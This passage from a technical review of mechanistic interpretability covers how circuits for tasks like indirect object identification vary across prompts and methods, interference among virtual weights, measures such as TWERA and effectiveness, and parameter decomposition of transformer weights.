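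An additional test on IOI suggests that the consensus rule discards the features that select the name. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features as units. Ablating the 256 features in the IOI consensus circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between prompts. That is plausible, since a feature for "Mary" doesn't help in a sentence about Alice. In the four-prompt example, such features would be among the units that appear only once.

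The circuits also depend on the discovery method. Li and Subramani measure the overlap of two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

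### Circuits that follow the prompt format

Some of the variation between circuits for the same task follows the format of the prompts. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the template. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also tried sparse training, which tends to produce more compact circuits, but found no strong evidence that it solves this problem.

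*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a way of grouping examples without using their task labels. In the cross-task experiment, every group in all three models contained examples of only one task, and many contained only one variant of it. In GPT-2, for example, IOI prompts about two people and about three people fell into different groups.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the step that attribution graphs freeze, namely why each attention head attends where it does. Before normalisation, the attention score between positions $d$ and $s$ is

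$$x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the activation vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix of the head's weights. They split $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, and split the output of every earlier component along these directions. They then remove the most influential pieces, one at a time, until the head no longer attends strongly to that position. The pieces they had to remove are the "signals" that caused the attention, and repeating the procedure for earlier heads gives a circuit for the prompt.

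In GPT-2 Small, the IOI circuits split into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters based on the sentence's wording.

One attention head in GPT-2 helps to copy the correct name to the output in both clusters, but it receives different signals in each. If the correct name comes second, the main signal marks it as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A circuit that listed only components would include the head in both cases but not show this difference. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, though, and only 63% of the sampled signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fit.

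Other attempts to find more general circuits do not resolve the problem. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses IOI, bracket matching and the continuation of repeated text in GPT-2 Small. It inserts sparse autoencoders and transcoders into the model to make parts of its computation strictly linear. The title's distinction is between "end-to-end" circuits, which explain the model's output, and "local" ones, which explain an intermediate feature, not between one prompt and many.

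In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report circuits for whole tasks in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their figures are not reliable. They list results from a four-hour exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small, although they say the computation needed for such a search doubles with every additional unit. Their method also leaves out attention circuits, and their reference list credits the paper by Ge and colleagues to three other people.

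### Several circuits for the same prompts

Even a fixed set of prompts can have more than one circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that can do a task alone, with every other connection set to zero. Their program gives each of about 32,500 connections an on-or-off switch, then adjusts the switches to keep accuracy high and the number of connections low. After finding one circuit $R$, they search again with an added penalty for using the same connections:

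$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{e \in R} p_e.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of connections, $p_e$ is the probability that connection $e$ is switched on during the search, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another part of the objective favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

For IOI, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both had an accuracy of 100%, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 connections they found appeared in every circuit.

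With only the 11 shared connections, the model answered over 90% of IOI prompts correctly, and with only three of them it answered 86.7% correctly. Those three form a path from the input through the first MLP and a single late attention head to the output. Circuits can therefore be much more alike in how they work than a 4% overlap in connections suggests.

But Chen and colleagues found that removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Searches that excluded all three never found a circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues treated the two name orders as separate tasks, though, they found working circuits without any of the three connections. This fits Franco and colleagues' evidence that GPT-2 handles the two orders differently.

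Chen and colleagues' belief that the model uses all these circuits in normal operation is less certain. Removing the first IOI circuit from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, although this left 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, so the second circuit must either depend on the connections it shares with the first or work only when most of the network is off. Adjusting 32,500 switches to improve performance is also a kind of training, and it could produce a subnetwork that does the task in a way the full model doesn't.

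Other discovery methods gave unstable results too. Changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed the circuit found by EAP, an earlier version of EAP-IG. Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect this variety in large networks. If each connection adds a small amount to the evidence for an answer, many different subsets will have almost the same total. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets, and any subset whose total exceeds the margin between the right answer and the wrong one can serve as a circuit.

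*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether structural differences of this kind matter. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so the answer after A B C D … A B C is D. The experiments used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and five sets of tokens that differed in how common their tokens were in the training data. Three searches for each pair of model and token set gave 75 circuits.

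The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but the connections specific to one set of tokens also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect distinct mechanisms, as they did in a control experiment with small transformers that had learned to use separate components for two different rules. They found no reliable sign of distinct mechanisms in the copying task.

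The way researchers evaluate a circuit can obscure this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including those the search had rejected. In these experiments, doing so raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Wrong units or no single mechanism?

These results could mean that researchers are using the wrong units. MLP blocks are too large, because different tasks can use different parts of the same block, and neurons may be too small, because each prompt needs its own set of them. In Gemma 2 2B, features behaved much like neurons, although they had seemed a natural compromise. They were about as specific as neurons, and their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary, since it comes from one model and sparse autoencoders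 have known flaws such as feature splitting. Parameter components, which divide up a network's weights rather than its activations, are another candidate.

The results could also mean that the network has no single mechanism for the task. The best evidence for this is the difference between the two name orders in GPT-2, because Franco and colleagues compared the signals as well as the components that carry them. Low overlap between circuits is much weaker evidence, given the results on copying. "Indirect object identification" is a category people chose, and a network may have learned it as two or more separate tasks.

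The consensus rule can fail even when the units are right and the network is simple. In the example network, the circuit for an input is $h_1$ if $x_1$ is larger and $h_2$ if $x_2$ is larger. Suppose $x_1$ is larger in 520 of 1,000 sampled inputs. The consensus circuit at $P = 50\%$ is then $h_1$ alone, with a reuse of 52%, and it outputs zero on the other 480 inputs. Another sample could just as easily give $h_2$. A correct account needs both neurons and the condition under which each is active, and no fixed list of units includes that condition.

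For IOI, the counterpart might be a rule such as "copy the name that appears only once", plus an account of which features represent each name and which cues mark it in each kind of sentence. Li and Subramani raise a similar idea when they ask whether a circuit should be a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs. A flexible definition could fit almost any result, so such an account should have to predict which units will matter on a new template before anyone patches them.

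## Reading connections that hold for every input

Unlike its activations, a network's weights stay the same for every input. If researchers could read the connections between features directly from the weights, they would have an account of the network that doesn't depend on any prompt, much as a programmer can read a program without running it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes this as an ambitious hope for the field.

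*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of what an experiment on a single prompt can't show. Suppose that patching one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. This wouldn't tell us whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether there are prompts where the Polish surname feature is active and the later one isn't.

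### The part of a connection that stays fixed

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every attention layer and MLP reads this vector and adds its output to it. When transcoders stand in for the MLPs, each feature $s$ has a direction $e_s$ that it reads and a direction $d_s$ that it writes. A feature with activation $a_s$ adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream. The total input to a later feature $t$, before its threshold, is the inner product of $e_t$ with the stream $x$. Since $x$ is a sum, this input is a sum too:

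$$e_t \cdot x = \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) + \text{contributions from attention and the original tokens}.$$

Feature $s$ therefore contributes $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$. The activation $a_s$ depends on the input, while the inner product

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

is the same for every input. Researchers call it a *virtual weight*, because it acts as a weight between the two features although no such number is stored in the network. The term goes back to work on attention heads by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature writes to several layers, so $d_s$ is the sum of what it writes before $t$ reads the stream.

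The split into a fixed part and a changing part relies on two approximations. First, the transcoder stands in for the MLP, so it has to match the MLP well. Second, most transformers rescale the stream before each layer by a factor that varies with the input, but Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant.

The same calculation works for tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the largest inner products were name endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Without anyone having to read any text, this suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

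As a test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features without seeing the text that activated them. They could only trace circuits on prompts identified by number and look up fixed connections. One feature received input from semicolon features at the current position, and from features for years, surnames and opening brackets at earlier positions. They correctly guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Many of the texts that activated it most also had a comma before the year, but no comma feature had appeared in the circuit. When they compared a citation with and without the comma, the activation was almost the same (12.5 and 12.1). Someone who had only read the texts might have wrongly included the comma in the feature's label.

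Other attempts went less well. A second feature responded only to "caught", mainly in phrases like "He was caught", although its connections had suggested that it responded to past-tense words for catching, including "captured". Its activation was 20.0 for "He was caught" and 0.8 for "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, these figures became 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction. The researchers never found the right description for another feature.

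### Three features in two dimensions

Virtual weights have a more basic problem, which appears even when every feature is correct. Suppose an early layer has features for "Paris", "chess" and "protein", and a later layer has features for "France", "board game" and "biology". The network needs only three connections, one from each early feature to the matching later feature. But the residual stream has only two dimensions, so the three pairs have to share them. "Paris" writes in the direction (1, 0), "chess" in (0, 1) and "protein" in (0.8, −0.6), and each later feature reads the direction that its matching early feature writes.

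The virtual weight from "Paris" to "biology" is then $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times (-0.6) = 0.8$. The full set is:

| From | To "France" | To "board game" | To "biology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "chess" | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| "protein" | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 |

The network can work perfectly even though someone who read this table as a program would conclude that Paris has a lot to do with biology. If the early features occur one at a time with an activation of 1, and each later feature needs an input above 0.9, then "Paris" activates only "France", and its 0.8 connection to "biology" has no effect. But if the activation of "Paris" rose to 1.2, "biology" would receive 0.96 and become active by mistake.

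The 0.8 is an *interference weight*, a virtual weight that exists only because features share space and that is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. Better directions would reduce the problem but not remove it, because any three directions in a plane include at least one pair whose inner product has an absolute value of 1/2 or more.

Real models have connections that look like interference. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few made sense, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Others were to features for peptides, car design and Base64, a way of encoding data as text. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens to see which connected features were active together. A significant share of even the very largest positive weights connected features that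 were never active together in those tokens. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

Ignoring small weights does not reliably remove interference, because useful weights can be small and interference weights can be large. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, showed this with small networks trained on known tasks. In the simplest case, the network had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and recover them. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size.

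Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if training could adjust the virtual weights directly. The second removes each virtual weight in turn and measures the effect on the loss. Both need far too much computation for a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

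It's also not obvious that an explanation should leave interference out. Olah and colleagues think it can probably be ignored when judging whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Leaving out the 0.8 in the table is harmless for a claim about typical inputs, but it would be a mistake for a claim that the network never confuses Paris with biology.

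### Counting only features that are active together

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) is the average contribution of $s$ to $t$ over a large sample of text, counting only the places where $t$ is active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}.$$

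A feature's weak activations often have little to do with its main meaning. The *target-weighted* version (TWERA) therefore gives more weight to places where $t$ is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

For the game feature, ranking by TWERA removed peptides, car design and Base64 from the top of the list, kept ultimate frisbee, and added billiards, sudoku, bingo and blackjack.

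But the correction can reorder connections that have nothing to do with interference. The fraction in the TWERA formula is the average activation of $s$, weighted by the activation of $t$. Here are three invented connections to the same target:

| Virtual weight | Weighted average activation of the source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

The first connection disappears, as intended. The third moves ahead of the second although its virtual weight is 50 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found many very small virtual weights with large TWERA values. For example, the top inputs to the game feature included features for commas and for the words "of" and "in". Some of these connections may be real, since "the game of" often comes before a name, but they may also rank highly only because the tokens are common.

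Both corrections also miss inhibition. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress features that make the model say it can't answer. The more reliably they do this, the less often the two kinds of feature are active together, and the more the corrections hide the connection. If the suppression always works, ERA and TWERA are both zero.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA depends on the dataset used to measure which features are active together, so it is not a property of the weights alone. Anyone reporting a TWERA ranking should therefore state its domain, as with any other global explanation.

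### A circuit for 10,000 additions

Another way to reduce interference is to choose a narrow domain and keep only the features that are active in it. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 10,000 addition problems they had used to check feature labels, keeping every feature active on at least ten of the problems. Their published map for the 18-layer model, which answers 98.6% of the problems correctly, covers 2,931 features.

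Within this set, most connections made sense without any correction for co-activation. They follow a general pattern:

1. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, for instance when it ends in 9.
2. These connect to features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
3. The combination features connect to features for the sum. "The sum ends in 5" receives input from the combination of 6 and 9, and also from that of 7 and 8.
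4. Features at each of these steps can also raise the probability of suitable answers directly.

Other features compute the approximate size of the sum in parallel. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers, so the circuit looks more like a set of rules of thumb than the column-by-column method taught in school. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows this circuit on one input.

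This is the best example so far of a readable set of connections for a whole domain, but addition is unusually favourable because the activation plots describe each feature completely. The map also covers only direct connections at a single position, and attention has to bring the two numbers to that position first. Ameisen and colleagues report interventions for addition only on 36 + 59, so the evidence for the other problems comes from the weights and the activation plots.

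They also had some success outside arithmetic. In Haiku, the fixed inputs to features for harmful requests came from features for specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found connections between features hard to understand globally, which they blame on interference and attention.

### Connections that pass through attention

Features at different positions can affect each other only through attention. If an attention head draws on the position of feature $s$ with strength $A$, then $s$ contributes

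$$A\, a_s\,\big(e_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_s\big)$$

to feature $t$, where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to what it moves. The part in brackets is again the same for every input, but there is a different value for each head, and more for every chain of heads in successive layers. These values have little meaning without an account of when $A$ is large.

Dunefsky and colleagues read such connections successfully for one head in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to complete a year later than 1737. The researchers took the features with the most variable activations in a late MLP and traced their strongest fixed connections through the head back to the first layer. The tokens they found there included two-digit numbers, although these make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The late features respond to years within a certain range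 and promote the years that follow. But the researchers already knew which head and MLP to look at, from earlier work and from tracing a prompt.

An account of when $A$ is large has to deal with pairs of features. The attention scores that Franco and colleagues split into signals can also be split into terms of the form

$$a_i\, a_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}\, \Omega\, v_j\big),$$

where feature $i$ is active at the position that receives information, feature $j$ is active at the position that supplies it, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $\Omega$ is the same matrix of the head's weights as in that analysis. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to fill a gap in the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally". Haiku attends to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When they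 removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues still work out these pairs one prompt at a time. A global list would need an entry for every pair of features in every head. Their method also replaces transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so influences that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. They warn that the resulting connections could be highly specific to one prompt.

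### Every connection in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues chose a transformer small enough to avoid most of these difficulties. It has one layer, so there are no chains of attention heads, and it doesn't rescale the residual stream. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on English text and code and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP.

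They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and *logits*, the scores the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The 5,120 possible inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit, through attention | 84 million |
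| Input to feature, through attention | 84 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 105 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model exactly.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The logit for "E" is the sum of contributions from the current input, from attention and from the MLP. These contributions are highest for other tokens ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but "E" has the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score.

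The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the model's predictions, it makes them worse. Training doesn't remove it because the model has no separate parameter for it. All the weights from tokens to logits come from vectors of 256 numbers, and changing the vectors for "IN" or "utions" would also change thousands of other connections.

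Both tokens have obvious meanings, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the result. Turner and colleagues say this is the first time anyone has identified an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues use two measures. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, it is

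$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the correct token})\big].$$

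A positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. Both measures are in nats, the unit of the model's loss.

Suppose a token has a large weight to a continuation that never occurs and a smaller weight to a plausible one. With invented numbers and $s = 1$, the two measures are:

| Weight | Probability of the continuation | How often it is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
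| 2 | 0.0001 | never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 30% of the time | 0.026 | 0.024 |

The larger weight has less than a hundredth of the effect, because adding to the logit of a very unlikely token barely changes any probability. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top continuations are also in capitals.

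Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script, which is misleading. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

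Effectiveness also handles inhibition better than TWERA does. For a connection into a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without the connection, so a negative weight that keeps the feature inactive counts as effective. This helped them understand a feature that activates at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but other contributions from position, which arrive through attention, roughly cancel these. The most effective weights are negative ones from other kinds of blank space. Attention provides similar input at line breaks and other blank space, and the negative weights largely cancel it everywhere except at line breaks.

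Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each of the six groups was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful.

### What remains after pruning

If interference were the only obstacle, removing the ineffective weights should leave a small set of useful ones. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text.

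| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average (as a geometric mean), so removing the first 70% of the weights does very little harm to performance. But the remaining 99 million connections are still 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, performance suffered badly.

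A better way of choosing weights would probably make little difference. Helpfulness is the most direct measure of whether a weight matters, but measuring it for every weight would take too much computation. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were estimated to have positive average helpfulness. Counting only those whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero still left tens of percent, which corresponds to tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model.

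Many of these weights help only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. The figure of 8 million is more encouraging, but it is still more than twice the number of original parameters. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

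They conclude that identifying interference is necessary for reading global circuits but not sufficient. The model was tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. The argument doesn't depend on those percentages, because a list of connections can be too long to read even if every connection on it is useful.

### Looking for better units

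The length of the list depends on the units at each end of the connections. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word, 2,000 can begin one, and each token in the first group promotes every token in the second by the same amount. Listing these connections token by token takes two million weights, and pruning can't shorten the list because every weight is helpful. Adding two units, "a word has just ended" and "a new word begins", reduces the list to 3,001 weights: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the units, and 2,000 out of the second.

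Turner and colleagues suspect that the model needs a change of this kind, perhaps with tokens grouped by language or part of speech. Their transcoder could also be better, since several of its features respond to unrelated things. Each attention head probably has several functions, too.

Their measures offer a way to recognise better units. Researchers could rewrite the model's connections in the new units, then check whether they can discard the vast majority as ineffective or harmful and keep a small helpful set. People would still have to understand the units, and they would have to work out how the remaining connections combine, because all the tokens compete for probability. In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, even a perfect list of the connections from "IN" would not explain why the model chose "E", since attention and the MLP contributed to that choice too.

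## Splitting the weights into parts that can be recombined

Any list of virtual weights depends on which units the researchers chose. *Parameter decomposition* looks for units in the network's own weights instead. It splits the weights into parameter components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for the network to need only a few components on any one input, so that removing the others does not change the output.

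The weights into the two hidden neurons of the example network form a matrix, which splits into two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}.$$

Component $A$ contains the weights into $h_1$, and $B$ contains those into $h_2$. The network needs only $A$ when $x_1$ is larger and only $B$ when $x_2$ is larger. In the first case, $h_2$ is inactive and stays inactive if we multiply $B$ by any number between 0 and 1. Each component here belongs to one neuron, but a component can spread over many neurons or attention heads.

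### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component has a value for every weight in the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then trains the $k$ components with the largest estimated contributions so that their sum gives the same output as the original network. Training also keeps the sum of all the components close to the original weights and penalises components of high *rank*, which is the number of independent input directions that affect a matrix's output.

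*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with this version. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The method finds the right components only for a narrow range of $k$, and for a real network nobody knows the right $k$ in advance. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

Their stochastic version uses components of rank one, each confined to a single weight matrix:

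$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Such a component measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A separate *importance function*, trained at the same time, gives each component a value $g_c(x)$ between 0 (removable on the input $x$) and 1 (needed). The program then replaces $W$ with

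$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c,$$

where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed component keeps its full strength, while a removable one can take any strength from zero to full. Training pushes the output with $W'$ towards the original output and pushes the importance values towards zero.

The stochastic version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended it to transformers. In a two-layer model trained to continue repeated text, they found the expected two-step circuit. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active components. Two were active only on Bryant's name. Suppressing their directions made the model much less likely to answer "basketball"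 and had little effect on the sentence about golf.

Random strengths rarely hit the worst combination. For the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an optimiser that searches for the strengths $r_c$ that change the output most. Their training objective has five terms:

- The output must stay close to the original when the removable components take the worst strengths the optimiser can find.
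- It must also stay close when they take random strengths.
- A penalty on total importance keeps the number of needed components per input low.
- A further penalty applies to components that the network needs often.
- The components must sum to the original weights. Any remainder becomes an extra component that always counts as removable.

In the example network, the fourth term favours splitting the first matrix into $A$ and $B$. The matrix already has rank one, because its output depends only on $x_1 - x_2$. Leaving it whole would also give one needed component per input, so the penalty on total importance is the same either way. But the network would need the whole matrix all the time, whereas it needs $A$ and $B$ about half the time each.

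### Adding up explanations of single inputs

Without the requirement that people can remove the unneeded components in any combination, and not only all together, a decomposition can be entirely made up. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, a lookup table. For each input, we make up a component that gives the right output on that input, and mark it as needed only there. We then add one last component, which no input needs, to make the total equal the original weights.

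This decomposition reproduces every output with one component per input, but it explains nothing, because we could write the entries without looking inside the network and they would not help with new inputs.

In the example network, the inputs (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) both give the output 0.4. One made-up component, $P$, sends half of $x_1$ to $h_1$, and another, $Q$, sends half of $x_2$ to $h_1$.

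| Components switched on | Output at (0.8, 0.4) | Output at (0.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $Q$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $P$ and $Q$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $A$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

$P$ alone is right on the first input and $Q$ alone is right on the second, but $P$ and $Q$ together are wrong on both inputs. $A$ and $B$ together are right on both.

The condition that rules out the lookup table concerns the union of two sets of components. Let $S_x$ be the components that the network needs on the input $x$, and $S_z$ those it needs on $z$. All of them together must still give the right output on both inputs:

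$$f(x \mid S_x \cup S_z) \approx f(x \mid S_x), \qquad f(z \mid S_x \cup S_z) \approx f(z \mid S_z).$$

This follows from the requirement about combinations. If a component is needed on $z$ but not on $x$, it can be removed on $x$, so turning it on or off there must make no difference.

When the condition holds, researchers can explain two inputs separately and then combine the explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to work up in this way from single prompts to narrow tasks, and eventually to the whole network. A consensus circuit, by contrast, leaves out whatever does not recur across prompts.

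The requirement also discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition replaced one mechanism with several narrow copies and marked only one as needed on each input, switching on the others would make the mechanism's output too large.

The condition rules out more when the domain is larger. With only two inputs, we could still satisfy it using made-up components that each give zero on the other input. In two dimensions, we cannot do this for thousands of inputs. But the components needed over a large domain together make up more or less the whole network, so combining explanations only helps if people can understand the components and know when the network needs each one.

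### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a broad collection of text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs and found 9,972 components in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each position in the text.

With only the needed components switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these components leave out much of what it learned later.

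Bushnaq and colleagues compared the decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. At a given number of active units, the decomposition raised the loss less than standard transcoders did. But standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's output, while the decomposition is trained to match the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, the decomposition no longer had an advantage. Some of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for the decomposition.

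However, these transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. Those trained on exact inputs from the original model raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three test conditions. This fits the idea that its components are pieces of the original computation and not a substitute for it.

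A test for feature splitting found good evidence against it. The researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number of available components. By a stricter count than before, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

A second test is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the components in a small decomposition. But components from different runs often don't match closely. Between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best matches had an average similarity of about 0.5 (where 1 means identical), compared with 0.81 for standard transcoders that each cover one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.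 If so, a global explanation built from one set of components is one of several possible.

### Attention spread over several heads

The decomposition was more clearly useful for attention, where a single operation can spread over several heads. In the second attention layer, a pair of components makes the model attend to recent tokens. One acts at the position that receives information, and the other at the position that supplies it. Both are active on almost every token and have substantial weights in several of the layer's six heads. Ablating the receiving component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Ablating other components of the same kind made hardly any difference.

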